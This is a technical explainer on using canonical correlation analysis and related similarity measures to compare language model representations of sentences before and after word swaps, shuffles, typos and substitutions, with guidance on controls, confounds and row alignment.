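# Canonical correlation analysis for comparing sentence representations under word swaps and other perturbations

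## What is compared, and what the comparison can answer

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for finding how much two sets of measurements have in common. Researchers use it to compare the numbers that neural networks compute internally. For example, an experimenter can swap two words in a sentence, run both versions through a language model and measure how much the internal numbers differ. If swaps that break up a grammatical phrase changed those numbers more than otherwise similar swaps that keep phrases whole, that would be evidence that the model's internal state depends on phrase structure, or on something that closely tracks it.

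Researchers more often look for grammar inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's internal representations. Probes need labelled examples, and their accuracy is an uncertain guide to how much of the property the model itself encodes. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) offer word swaps as a complement to probes. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters change a stimulus in a controlled way and record how neural activity responds.

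### From words to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, BERT adds together three vectors, or lists of numbers: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. A stack of layers then transforms the result, and each layer takes in and puts out one vector per token. The smaller of the two main versions of BERT has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The vectors that the layers put out, called hidden vectors, are the model's representations of the tokens, and the numbers in them are also called activations.

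Information passes between tokens through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes attention as a calculation on queries, keys and values, three vectors that the layer derives from each token. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key (a dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way), scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A word's vector therefore contains information from other words after a single layer, and later layers mix these combined vectors further.

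Models differ in which words can contribute to a token's representation. In BERT, each token can draw on the whole sentence, and the model is trained to fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. In GPT, an earlier OpenAI model of the same size, each token can draw only on the context to its left. GPT-2, a larger version of GPT, has the same restriction. It is trained to predict the next word from all the previous ones, according to the tf-transformers documentation page *OpenAI GPT2*.

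This difference affects which vectors a word swap can change. Swapping the third and fourth words of "The tired nurse opened the window" gives "The tired opened nurse the window". At BERT's input, only the two moved words have new vectors, and only because their positions have changed. One layer later, all six vectors can differ, including the one for "window", which has not moved. In GPT-2, the vectors for "The" and "tired" stay the same in every layer because nothing to their left has changed. An average over all the words of a sentence in GPT-2 would therefore include vectors that the swap could not change, and their number depends on where the swap falls.

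Researchers must also choose what counts as the representation of a sentence. BERT places a special marker in front of every input, and classifiers built on BERT use the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole input. Devlin and colleagues caution that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been trained further on a task. Alleman and colleagues instead keep the vectors of all the words together, because attention may spread information about one word across the whole sentence.

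### The activation matrix

An activation matrix is a table of the vectors that one layer of a model produces for a set of sentences, with one row per sample and one column per dimension of the layer. If the samples are words, 400 sentences of 20 words each give 8,000 rows, and the smaller BERT gives 768 columns. A second table of the same size holds the vectors for the swapped sentences. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this layout. Other papers, including one by Alleman and colleagues, put samples in columns and dimensions in rows, so anyone who borrows code should check which layout it uses.

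Each row of the table is the layer's response to one sample, a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Each column is the response of one neuron, meaning one dimension of the layer, to every sample in the dataset. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on the columns. It defines a neuron as the list of its outputs over a dataset, and a layer as everything that weighted sums of those lists can produce (the subspace they span). *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) adopts the same definition and notes that the term "activation vector" is used for both rows and columns.

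The column view allows layers of different sizes to be compared, such as one with 768 neurons and one with 1,024, because columns from any two layers have the same length when the samples are the same. The rows must be in the same order, so that row 50 is the same sample in both tables. The column view also ties every result to the dataset. Raghu and colleagues wanted to know how neurons represent a particular body of data, and had little interest in how neurons respond to random input. A score computed on short questions therefore describes how the model handles short questions, and may not hold for long newspaper sentences.

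### Two questions that look alike

Researchers apply a similarity measure to such pairs of tables to answer two different questions, which are easy to confuse because the software is often the same.

A word-swap experiment tests whether a model represents a sentence differently after the swap. Both tables of activations come from the same layer of the same model, so column 300 is the same neuron in each, and the two can be subtracted directly. Alleman and colleagues' main measure, which they call distortion, does roughly this. It standardizes the activations, compares each word's vector after the swap with its vector before, and adjusts the distance for sentence length.

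Much of the literature on similarity measures instead examines whether two models, two layers, or two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) represent the same sentences alike. Subtraction fails here because column 300 of one model has no particular relation to column 300 of another, even if the two share a design and differ only in their random starting weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this missing correspondence a key challenge in analysing hidden representations. Checkpoints of a single training run are a less clear case, because the neuron is the same one throughout, but its role may change as the weights around it change.

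Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same task from different random starts. The most active neurons of the two networks looked nothing alike. But when they used CCA to find matching combinations of neurons, the leading pairs were almost identical, apart from an occasional reversal of sign. Researchers brought CCA to neural networks because it supplies an alignment where none exists beforehand. Word-swap experiments do not need one, so using CCA for them is optional, and the consequences depend on what the method ignores.

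### Canonical correlation and invariance

An ordinary correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Canonical correlation analysis extends this to two tables. It finds a weighted sum of the first table's columns and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower table. The output is a series of correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order, and an average of them can serve as the similarity score.

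Canonical correlation analysis can find shared information that column-by-column correlations understate. Suppose one table has two uncorrelated columns of equal spread, and the other holds their sum and their difference. No column in one table has a correlation stronger than about 0.7 with any column in the other. But half the sum of the second table's columns is exactly one of the original columns, and half their difference is the other. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, because the two tables carry the same information in different coordinates.

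A similarity score is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the activations leaves the score unchanged. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, made invariance the starting point of the method. In one of his examples, a researcher may record shoulder height with either the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head or full stature. Either pair can be calculated from the other, and Hotelling wanted a measure of relation to other variables that would not depend on which pair was recorded. CCA is invariant to any linear mixing or rescaling of the columns that another linear transformation could undo.

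There is a good argument for using such a measure to compare networks. A layer's output normally goes through a linear step before the network uses it again. If one network's activations are an invertible linear transformation of another's, the weights of its next layer can include the inverse transformation, and the two networks will behave identically. Kornblith and colleagues accept this argument but think the invariance goes too far. Training does not treat all coordinates alike, and the directions in which activations vary most tend to be similar across trained networks. CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so it gives the same score to two networks that agree only in the directions that vary most as to two that agree only in the directions that vary least.

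The argument from the next layer is also much weaker for word swaps. It relies on the following weights being free to compensate, but in a word-swap experiment they are fixed. The same weights receive the original and the altered activations, so a remixing that CCA does not detect still changes the next layer's input and can alter the model's output. If the sample is large enough, a CCA score near 1 after a swap means that a linear map could recover most of the original activations from the altered ones, over the sample as a whole. It does not show that the model treats the two versions alike. Distance shows that the vectors have moved, but does not distinguish a reversible shift from a loss of information. It can, however, be measured on a single sentence, whereas CCA needs many samples. Alleman and colleagues pooled the words of 400 sentences to get enough, and consider CCA unsuitable as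 a measure for individual sentences.

### How CCA came to word swaps

Hotelling's other illustrations were wind speeds, marksmanship, mental tests and crop prices. CCA was a general statistical tool for some eighty years before it was used to study deep networks. Researchers had used it to compare modelled with measured brain activity and to train multilingual word embeddings, but Raghu and colleagues state that nobody had compared deep representations with it before their 2017 paper. They worked mainly with image classifiers. Their method, SVCCA, keeps only the directions of highest variance in each table before applying CCA, because CCA alone does not show how much a direction mattered to the original layer.

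A year later, Morcos and colleagues tracked the canonical correlations during training and found that many were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They interpreted the corresponding directions as noise. A plain average of the correlations weights noise as heavily as everything else, so it understates how similar two layers are. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations.

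In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, replacing CCA with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They proved that any measure with CCA's full invariance becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are samples. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the samples in one table with the pattern in the other, and is unaffected only by rotations and uniform rescaling. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) still distinguishes CCA, SVCCA and CKA by which changes to the representations leave each measure unaffected.

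Alleman and colleagues applied CCA to word-swapped sentences in 2021. Their main measure was distortion, and they used CCA and PWCCA to check that their results did not depend on that choice. In the main text, they report this check for shuffled groups of words and for swapped phrases, but they give only the distortion for swaps of two adjacent words.

### The order of work

The experimenter first decides which property to test and designs a control swap that matches the swap of interest in everything except that property. Ideally, this happens before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a control afterwards that makes the result look good. The experimenter then collects the two activation matrices and aligns their rows, so that each word is in the same row of both, before computing the comparison.

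The raw score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score the same measure gives to two unrelated matrices of the same size. With CCA the chance level can be far above zero, because a search over hundreds of columns will find strong correlations in noise if there are few samples. The last step is to check the score against the model's behaviour, since a swap may change the activations a lot without affecting what the model does. The experimenter looks for a matching change in the model's output or, failing that, in the performance of a probe. Alleman and colleagues trained probes on intact sentences and measured how much less probable the correct grammatical labels became after two words were swapped.

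## Choosing the word swap and its control

A word swap moves words to new positions, gives them new neighbours, separates words that usually occur together, and may break up a phrase. Any of these changes could cause a similarity score to fall after the swap, so the control swap has to make all of them except the one under test.

Alleman and colleagues used three designs on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a parse tree for every sentence. One of their examples is "The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit". In the treebank, the possessive 's is a separate word, so the sentence has ten words.

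### Shuffling blocks of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To shuffle n-grams, the experimenter cuts the sentence from left to right into blocks of n words, lets any leftover words form a shorter block, and puts the blocks in random order. Alleman and colleagues varied n from 1 to 7 and used only sentences of at least ten words. Their example becomes:

- n = 1: "market pessimism the 's Detroit in The gloomy reflects outlook"
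- n = 2: "'s pessimism in Detroit The market reflects the gloomy outlook"
- n = 5: "the gloomy outlook in Detroit The market 's pessimism reflects"

All ten words change position in each version, but of the nine pairs of neighbours in the original, none survive when n is 1, six survive when n is 2, and eight survive when n is 5. The design therefore varies how much local context remains while keeping the number of moved words roughly constant. If a layer builds its representations only from a word's nearest neighbours, shuffling large blocks should barely affect it. This isolates the scale of context that a layer uses, but it is a poor test of grammar because the sentence is cut by word count rather than at phrase boundaries, and small blocks break more phrases than large ones.

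A short sentence has few blocks to shuffle when n is large. A ten-word sentence has only two when n is 5 or more, and a random ordering of two blocks restores the original sentence half the time. Unless the experimenter rejects these unchanged sentences, they lower the average distortion for large n, which is the same effect the hypothesis predicts. The printed examples for n = 6 and n = 7 do not match the cutting rule, so anyone reproducing the design should follow the rule instead.

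### Swapping phrases

To test for phrases, Alleman and colleagues swapped two phrases and left the other words in place. They defined a phrase as a constituent that contains no smaller constituent. If "in Detroit" describes the outlook, the phrases in the example are "The market 's", "the gloomy outlook" and "Detroit". Swapping the first two gives "the gloomy outlook pessimism reflects The market 's in Detroit".

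The control swaps two spans of the same lengths as those in the phrase swap, but its spans cross phrase boundaries. For example, swapping "'s pessimism reflects" with "outlook in Detroit" gives "The market outlook in Detroit the gloomy 's pessimism reflects". Both swaps move six words by five places each and separate three pairs of adjacent words. The phrase swap keeps all three phrases whole, whereas the control breaks two of them.

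Alleman and colleagues describe matching only the lengths of the spans. This example also matches the distance between them, and one control span is at the edge of the sentence, as "The market 's" is. The two swaps still differ in that the phrase swap moves the capitalized "The" into the middle of the sentence, and the version of BERT in the main experiments distinguishes "The" from "the". Leaving the first word out of all swaps would avoid this.

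A harder problem is that swapping noun phrases often produces text that still resembles English, while swapping across phrase boundaries usually produces something stranger. A smaller change in the representation after phrase swaps could therefore mean that the model represents phrases, or only that its training data contained similar word sequences.

It also helps to separate the words that moved from those that stayed, since a new position alone can change a word's vector. Alleman and colleagues computed distortion for the two groups separately. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built the separation into the perturbation by shuffling every word in a sentence except the one under study, so any effect had to come from its context.

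Other studies move larger parts of the tree. According to *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), Taktasheva and colleagues extended perturbation studies to Swedish and Russian in 2021, and their methods included shuffling syntactic phrases and rotating subtrees around the root.

### Swapping neighbouring words

The most tightly controlled of the three designs swaps one pair of adjacent words per sentence. Every swap moves two words by one place, so swaps can differ in how they relate to the tree without differing in the amount of movement. Alleman and colleagues graded the swaps by tree distance, the number of steps between the two words in the tree. Words with the same parent are two steps apart, one up and one down. Each additional step crosses one more phrase boundary, so the number of boundaries a swap breaks is the tree distance minus two.

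| Words swapped | Result | Tree distance | Boundaries broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| gloomy, outlook | The market 's pessimism reflects the outlook gloomy in Detroit | 2 | 0 |
| 's, pessimism | The market pessimism 's reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit | 3 | 1 |
| reflects, the | The market 's pessimism the reflects gloomy outlook in Detroit | 4 | 2 |

The grading allows a stronger prediction than a comparison of two groups. If a layer encodes the hierarchy of phrases, distortion should rise with each additional boundary. If it encodes only whether two words belong together, distortion should jump once, between distance 2 and distance 3.

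The pairs still differ in other ways, such as part of speech. "Gloomy outlook" is an adjective and a noun, while "reflects the" is a verb and an article, and a model might react more strongly to a misplaced verb regardless of the tree. An experimenter with enough sentences could compare only pairs with the same parts of speech. Alleman and colleagues did address a different confound, which is how often the two words occur together.

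### Words that often occur together

Words in the same phrase tend to be words that often appear side by side. A model that had learned only which words go together, and nothing about grammar, might therefore react less to swaps within phrases. The usual measure of this tendency is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, v) = log( p(w, v) / (p(w) × p(v)) )

Here p(w, v) is the probability of finding the two words together, and p(w) and p(v) are the probabilities of finding each word separately. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

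Suppose a corpus contains a million adjacent pairs, and "gloomy" occurs 50 times per million words, "outlook" 200 times per million, and "gloomy outlook" 10 times in total. We would expect 0.01 such pairs by chance, so the ratio of observed to expected pairs is 1,000 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is about 6.9. If "reflects" occurs 100 times per million words, "the" 60,000 times per million, and "reflects the" 30 times in total, the ratio is only 5 and the PMI about 1.6. The second pair is three times as frequent as the first, but mostly because "the" is so common.

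Alleman and colleagues confirmed that pairs within a phrase include an extra cluster with high PMI. As a simple check, they split the swaps at the median PMI and compared swaps within and across phrases in each half. The difference between the two kinds of swap persisted in both halves.

Experimenters can also control co-occurrence when they build the sentences. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* applied a scramble from the brain-imaging literature to sentences given to language models. To minimize pointwise mutual information (PMI) among nearby words, the procedure begins by sorting a sentence's content words and function words into separate lists by odd and even position. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* compares this scramble with sentences presented backwards. Both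 are hard to parse, but a reversed sentence keeps related words close together. If a model's representations changed about as much under reversal as under the low-PMI scramble, loss of co-occurrence would be unlikely to explain the change.

### Removing a confound by regression

Dividing swaps into high and low PMI is crude, because PMI still varies within each half. Alleman and colleagues therefore used partially linear regression, which assumes a straight-line relation between the two quantities of interest but allows the confound to have an effect of almost any smooth shape. Let X be the distortion that a swap causes, Y the type of swap (for instance, 1 if it stays within a phrase and 0 if it crosses a boundary), and Z the confound. The model is:

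Y = βX + f(Z) + error

The curve f is a weighted sum of ten cubic splines, which are smooth functions made by joining pieces of cubic polynomials. The weights and β are estimated together.

The same β can be computed in two steps that are easier to picture. The experimenter first predicts distortion from PMI with a smooth curve, predicts swap type from PMI in the same way, and keeps the residuals from both. β is then the slope between the two sets of residuals. It measures whether swaps with more distortion than expected from their PMI also tend to cross boundaries. In BERT's last layer, adding PMI to the regression shrank the coefficient by about a quarter but left it clearly different from zero.

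In this equation, the distortion predicts the swap type, rather than the other way round. This direction does not affect the sign of β or whether it is zero, but it means that β is not the extra distortion from crossing a boundary.

Alleman and colleagues used the same method to control for the number of words moved. Swapping verb phrases had caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases, but verb phrases are generally longer. With swap size as Z, a strong difference remained in the intermediate layers. The researchers also ran the regression with the change in attention as Z to estimate how much of the swap's effect passes through attention, which is one of the steps by which a swap alters the representations.

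Regression removes only measured confounds. PMI estimates for rare pairs are noisy, and noise in Z leaves some of the confounding in place. The method also needs the confounds to overlap across swap types. If nearly all long swaps involve verb phrases, the result depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on comparisons between similar swaps. β captures only a linear relation, so β = 0 does not prove that distortion and swap type are unrelated.

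### Local and global disorder

Two perturbations that move the same number of words may not disturb a sentence equally. A perturbation can destroy a text's overall order while keeping nearly every word next to its neighbours, or separate almost all neighbouring words while preserving the overall order. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate measure for each kind of disorder.

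The Index Displacement Count (IDC) measures global disorder. It is the average distance that items have moved, divided by the length of the text. Direct Neighbour Displacement (DND) measures local disorder. It is the share of adjacent positions in the new text where the second item did not directly follow the first in the original. Clouâtre and colleagues compute both on characters, but the arithmetic works equally well on words. For the ten-word example it gives:

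| Perturbation | IDC (global) | DND (local) |
|---|---|---|
| One swap of neighbours from the table above | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Swap of two phrases | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Control for the phrase swap | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Shuffle, n = 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Shuffle, n = 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Shuffle, n = 5 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Words 1 and 2 swapped, 3 and 4, and so on | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Exchanging the two halves of the sentence (n = 5) moves every word five places, so IDC is 5/10. Only one of the nine adjacent pairs is new, so DND is 1/9. Swapping every word with its partner moves each word only one place but preserves none of the original adjacent pairs. With only one measure of disorder, an experimenter could attribute an effect of changed neighbours to distance moved, or the other way round. In the table, the phrase swap and its control have the same values on both measures, so neither kind of disorder can explain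 a difference between them.

The distinction also matters for older claims that language models are insensitive to word order. Clouâtre and colleagues found that the perturbations behind these claims mostly disturbed global order, whereas accuracy on language-understanding tests followed local disorder much more closely. However, their local disorder is largely inside words. Shuffling whole words leaves most characters next to their old neighbours, so character-level DND stays at roughly 0.2 or below. A study that moves only words should therefore compute DND on words. The "phrases" in their phrase shuffle are random runs of text, unrelated to a parse tree.

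The number of swaps can also be confounded with grammar. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, a brain-imaging study that Alleman and colleagues cite as a model for their approach, scrambled twelve-word sentences with 1, 3, 5 or 7 swaps of neighbouring words. The share of swaps that crossed a syntactic boundary rose from 71% with one swap to 87% with seven, so sentences with more swaps had also lost more of their grammar. Repeated swaps can also undo each other, so *Lexical-Semantic Content* used the edit distance between the original and scrambled sentences to make sure that none had.

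Experimenters who want finely graded disorder can draw word orders from the Mallows model. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* to make altered versions of ten European languages, and trained new models on them. The model gives each order a probability proportional to exp(−θd), where d is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original. A large positive θ keeps the sentence almost intact, zero makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence. Controlling disorder with θ alone is convenient, but d mostly reflects global order. It is 25 for the sentence with exchanged halves and only 5 for the one in which every pair of neighbours is broken.

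Mayer Martins and colleagues also recommend shuffling whole words rather than tokens. A tokenizer might split the Czech verb "maluje" (paints) into "ma" and "luje", and shuffling those tokens can break up the word as well as change the word order. In their experiments, shuffling tokens made text harder to predict than shuffling words did, especially in languages whose words split into more tokens.

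### Untrained models and models trained on shuffled text

A difference between a swap and its control could also come from the design of the network, because attention and position vectors respond to reordering even before training. Running the same sentences through a copy of the model with random starting weights measures this response. Alleman and colleagues did this for every model they tested. Distortion in the untrained copies was the same across layers and types of perturbation, so the pattern in the trained models must come from training.

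An untrained copy cannot show what kind of training matters, because it has learned neither word order nor vocabulary. A stricter control is a model trained on sentences whose words are in random order, which can learn which words appear in the same sentence but not how they are arranged. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on such text. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applied probes for grammatical relations to one of these versions and found considerably lower performance on all relations. Alleman and colleagues suggested repeating their swaps on such models. If phrase swaps still caused less distortion than their controls in these models, the difference would not be evidence that the model had learned about phrases from word order.

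### Replacing words and misspelling them

Perturbations can also change the words themselves. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six types of perturbation on Wikipedia passages, using GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Five of the six replace part of the text without changing its order.

| Perturbation | What it does | Keeps the words? | Keeps the token count? |
|---|---|---|---|
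| Character substitution | Replaces characters with random letters, digits or punctuation | No | Not always |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces characters with those on adjacent keys | No | Not always |
| Random token | Replaces tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary | No | Yes |
| Random word | Replaces words with random alphabetic tokens from the vocabulary | No | Not always |
| Synonym | Replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary | No, but keeps much of the meaning | Not always |
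| Shuffling | Reorders the tokens inside one stretch of text | Yes, unless it separates the pieces of a word | Yes |

A typo that splits a word into extra tokens puts every later row of the activation matrix out of step with the original.

The six perturbation types share a strength setting, but the same setting can cause different amounts of damage. At 30%, random token substitution replaces about three tokens in ten. Character substitution at 30% alters about 83% of five-letter words, since a word stays intact only if none of its five letters is changed. Shuffling at 30% affects only one continuous stretch of the text. If typos lower a score more than shuffling does at the same setting, part of the reason may be that they damage more words.

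Chan and colleagues handled this problem well in their test of adversarial substitutions. They paired each substitution, chosen to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict, with a random token in the same position.

Substituting a word can also change the grammar of a sentence. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) checks for this by parsing each sentence before and after the change and counting the nodes that must be added or deleted to turn one tree into the other. It compares this count with the average for random pairs of sentences. The check works best when the altered text still reads like a sentence, because a parser will usually produce a tree for scrambled words too, and that tree may mean very little.

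Substitutions and reorderings are most informative when used together. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares paraphrases, which reword a sentence without changing its meaning, with scrambled sentences, which keep the words but lose the structure. Similarity between the representations of different models fell only slightly when one model received paraphrases, but by about half when it received scrambled sentences. Without the paraphrases, a reader could not tell whether any change to the text would have lowered similarity as much.

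## Building two matched activation matrices

Once the swaps and their controls are ready, the experimenter runs every version of every sentence through the model and stores each layer's output vectors. To build two matrices from these vectors, the experimenter has to decide what one row represents and which row of the swapped matrix to pair with each row of the original. CCA does not correct for mismatched rows, so scrambling all the rows of one matrix would lower the score to about its chance level.

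### What one row stands for

The simplest option is one row per token. But tree distance and part of speech are properties of words, and a rare word may consist of several tokens, so Alleman and colleagues average the vectors of a word's tokens and use one row per word. To get one row per sentence, an experimenter can average all the vectors in the sentence (mean pooling), take the vector of BERT's opening [CLS] marker, or join all the word vectors end to end.

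| One row stands for | Rows from 400 sentences of 20 words | What it permits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8,000 or more | CCA, CKA and distance | A typo can change the number of rows |
| Word | 8,000 | The same, with a link to the parse tree | The result depends on how tokens are combined |
| Sentence (mean) | 400 | Comparing sentences without matching their words | Changes in different words can cancel out |
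| Sentence ([CLS]) | 400 | Comparing sentences without matching their words | Suits only models trained with the marker |
| Sentence (joined words) | 400, each with 15,360 numbers | Cosine or distance for a single sentence | Length varies from sentence to sentence |

In the smaller BERT, a joined vector has 15,360 numbers for a sentence of 20 words and 7,680 for a sentence of 10. CCA needs all sentences to share one set of columns, so it cannot use vectors of different lengths. Cosine similarity can, because it compares each sentence only with its own swapped version, which has the same number of words. Alleman and colleagues correlate the two joined vectors, treating each number as a sample. The result equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its own numbers.

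Mean pooling removes the problem of matching words, but it also makes the comparison less sensitive. BERT's input is a sum of token, position and segment vectors, and the average of those sums is the same whatever order the words are in. Any change in the average must therefore come from what the model does after that sum. If a swap shifts the verb's and noun's vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions, those shifts cancel in the average.

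The right sentence vector also depends on the model. *TransformerRanker* (2024), which describes a tool for choosing among pretrained models, uses mean pooling by default because some models were trained without a [CLS] marker. It suggests that the last word's vector may suit left-to-right models better. A marker at the front of the text would be useless in such a model because nothing precedes it, so its vector would be the same for every sentence.

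### How much the choice matters

A word's vector can be obtained from its tokens in several ways. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compares taking the first token, taking the last, joining the last two, averaging, and using weighted sums, including one whose weights come from a small neural network. Unlike taking the first token, the last or the average, methods with learned weights need a labelled task to train on, which is also a drawback of probes.

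Simple pooling methods can give quite different results. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes for grammatical properties of words reached an accuracy of 82.57% on the model mT5 when they used the last token of each word, and 75.28% when they used the average. The gap was similar for ByT5, a related model that splits text into bytes. Two studies that pool differently are therefore not measuring the same thing. The last token is not necessarily the better choice for word swaps, because a vector that is easier to probe need not respond more to a change of order.

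Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared three sentence vectors: the average of all token vectors, the [CLS] vector and the vector of one random token. They measured how close the three were in four BERT-family models, using 1,000 sentences in six languages. They then trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector for a large set of linguistic tasks. The table gives the mean scores on 19 tasks about word forms, mostly grammatical agreement.

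| Model | Average | [CLS] | Random token | Average and [CLS] vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 | Dissimilar |
| RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 | Close |
| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 | Almost at right angles |
| Electra | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 | Almost at right angles |

RoBERTa's average and [CLS] vectors point in similar directions, but the classifiers did far worse with [CLS] than with the average, and even worse than with a random token. Electra's two vectors are nearly at right angles but gave similar scores. Nastase and Merlo also tested whether the two kinds of vector encode phrase patterns in the same way. They trained a network on averaged vectors to recognize sentences with the same sequence of phrases, then tested it on [CLS] vectors without retraining. It scored 0.999 on Electra but only 0.174 on DeBERTa, where it did poorly even on the averaged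 vectors it had trained on.

So the angle between two kinds of vector does not determine whether they carry the same usable information. Nastase and Merlo tested only intact sentences, so their results cannot show which kind of vector changes most after a swap. Their results are still a good reason to choose one kind before looking at any scores, use it for both swaps and controls, and repeat the main comparison with another kind.

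### Pairing a word with itself or with its replacement

Swapping the middle words of "old dogs sleep late" gives "old sleep dogs late". The second row of the original matrix, which represents "dogs", can be paired with either the new vector for "dogs", now in third place, or the new vector in second place, which represents "sleep".

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. One encodes the word, with 5 for "old", 2 for "dogs", 8 for "sleep" and 1 for "late", and the other encodes the position. The two pairings then look like this:

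| Original row | Paired by word | Paired by position |
|---|---|---|
| old (5, 1) | old (5, 1) | old (5, 1) |
| dogs (2, 2) | dogs (2, 3) | sleep (8, 2) |
| sleep (8, 3) | sleep (8, 2) | dogs (2, 3) |
| late (1, 4) | late (1, 4) | late (1, 4) |

When rows are paired by word, the word neuron's correlation with itself is 1 and the position neuron's is 0.8. When the same activations are paired by position, the position neuron's correlation is 1 and the word neuron's falls to −0.2. Pairing by word tests how much a word's representation depends on its position and neighbours, while pairing by position tests how much the vector at a position depends on the word there.

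For questions about grammar, pairing by word is usually better, because the vectors of "dogs" and "sleep" would differ even if the model ignored word order. However, much of the variation between rows comes from word identity, which a swap does not change, so a score can stay high even if the context-dependent part of the representation has changed a lot. Comparing the score with that of a control swap is therefore more informative than the score alone.

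Alleman and colleagues pair by word when they compute distortion. Their formula is:

distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z and Z̃ hold the standardized vectors of the original and the swapped sentence. T is the number of words, and d is the number of columns. P is the matrix that reorders the words, and P⁻¹ puts them back. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Alleman and colleagues undo the reordering so that the distance reflects a change in structure and not just the different words now in each position.

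They do not state whether they also restored the original word order for CCA. They describe only stacking the word vectors of 400 sentences side by side, and the description of CCA in Alleman and colleagues' published workshop version does not mention restoring the order either. If they left the words in their new order, the CCA scores would reflect both changes in representation and mismatched words. A phrase swap and its control move the same number of words, so the mismatch would lower both scores, and the comparison between them might still be valid. But the scores themselves would be hard to interpret, especially for shuffles that move nearly every word. Anyone repeating the experiment should compute CCA twice, once with each word matched to itself and once with words matched by position.

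Chan and colleagues do not explicitly say how they paired rows after shuffling, but their wording suggests they did so by position. They note that typos and word substitutions prevent a strictly position-aligned comparison, whereas shuffling keeps the number of tokens the same, and they mention no step that restores the original order. Their CKA scores therefore probably compare different tokens with each other within the shuffled stretch.

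Restoring the original order is also easy to get wrong in code. Suppose a shuffle turns "old dogs sleep late" into "sleep old dogs late", so the program stores the order 3, 1, 2, 4. Applying that order again gives "dogs sleep old late", which is wrong. The program has to move the first row to third place, the second to first and the third to second. Testing with a swap of two single words does not reveal this error, because making the same swap twice restores the sentence. The error will show up if the program stores each row's word with its vector and checks that the words match after reordering.

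### When the number of tokens changes

Typos and substitutions can break the pairing even when every word stays in place. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", a single token, and its typo "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The typo increases the length of "a young swan" from three tokens to four.

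Cutting the longer version to three tokens makes the matrices equal in size, but it pairs "young" with "you" and "swan" with "neg", and discards the real counterpart of "swan". Chan and colleagues cut all their texts to 128 tokens and acknowledge that this fixes the matrix size but not the correspondence between tokens. Character substitutions and typos gave the lowest CKA scores in their experiments, but these scores reflect both changed representations and mismatched rows, so they are not good evidence that GPT-2's representations are more sensitive to typos than to shuffling.

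A word swap can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so a word that moves to the start of the text becomes a different token and may split into different pieces. This is another reason to leave the first word out of all swaps.

The usual remedy is to make one row per word, however many tokens the word has. The row can be the average of the token vectors or, in a left-to-right model, the vector of the last token, which is the only one that can draw on the whole word. *TokDrift* (2025) uses the last token for computer code, comparing its vector in each affected stretch before and after a rewrite that changes how the code splits into tokens. The first token would be a poor choice in such a model because, in "youneg" for example, the model computes the vector for "you" before it reaches the rest of the word.

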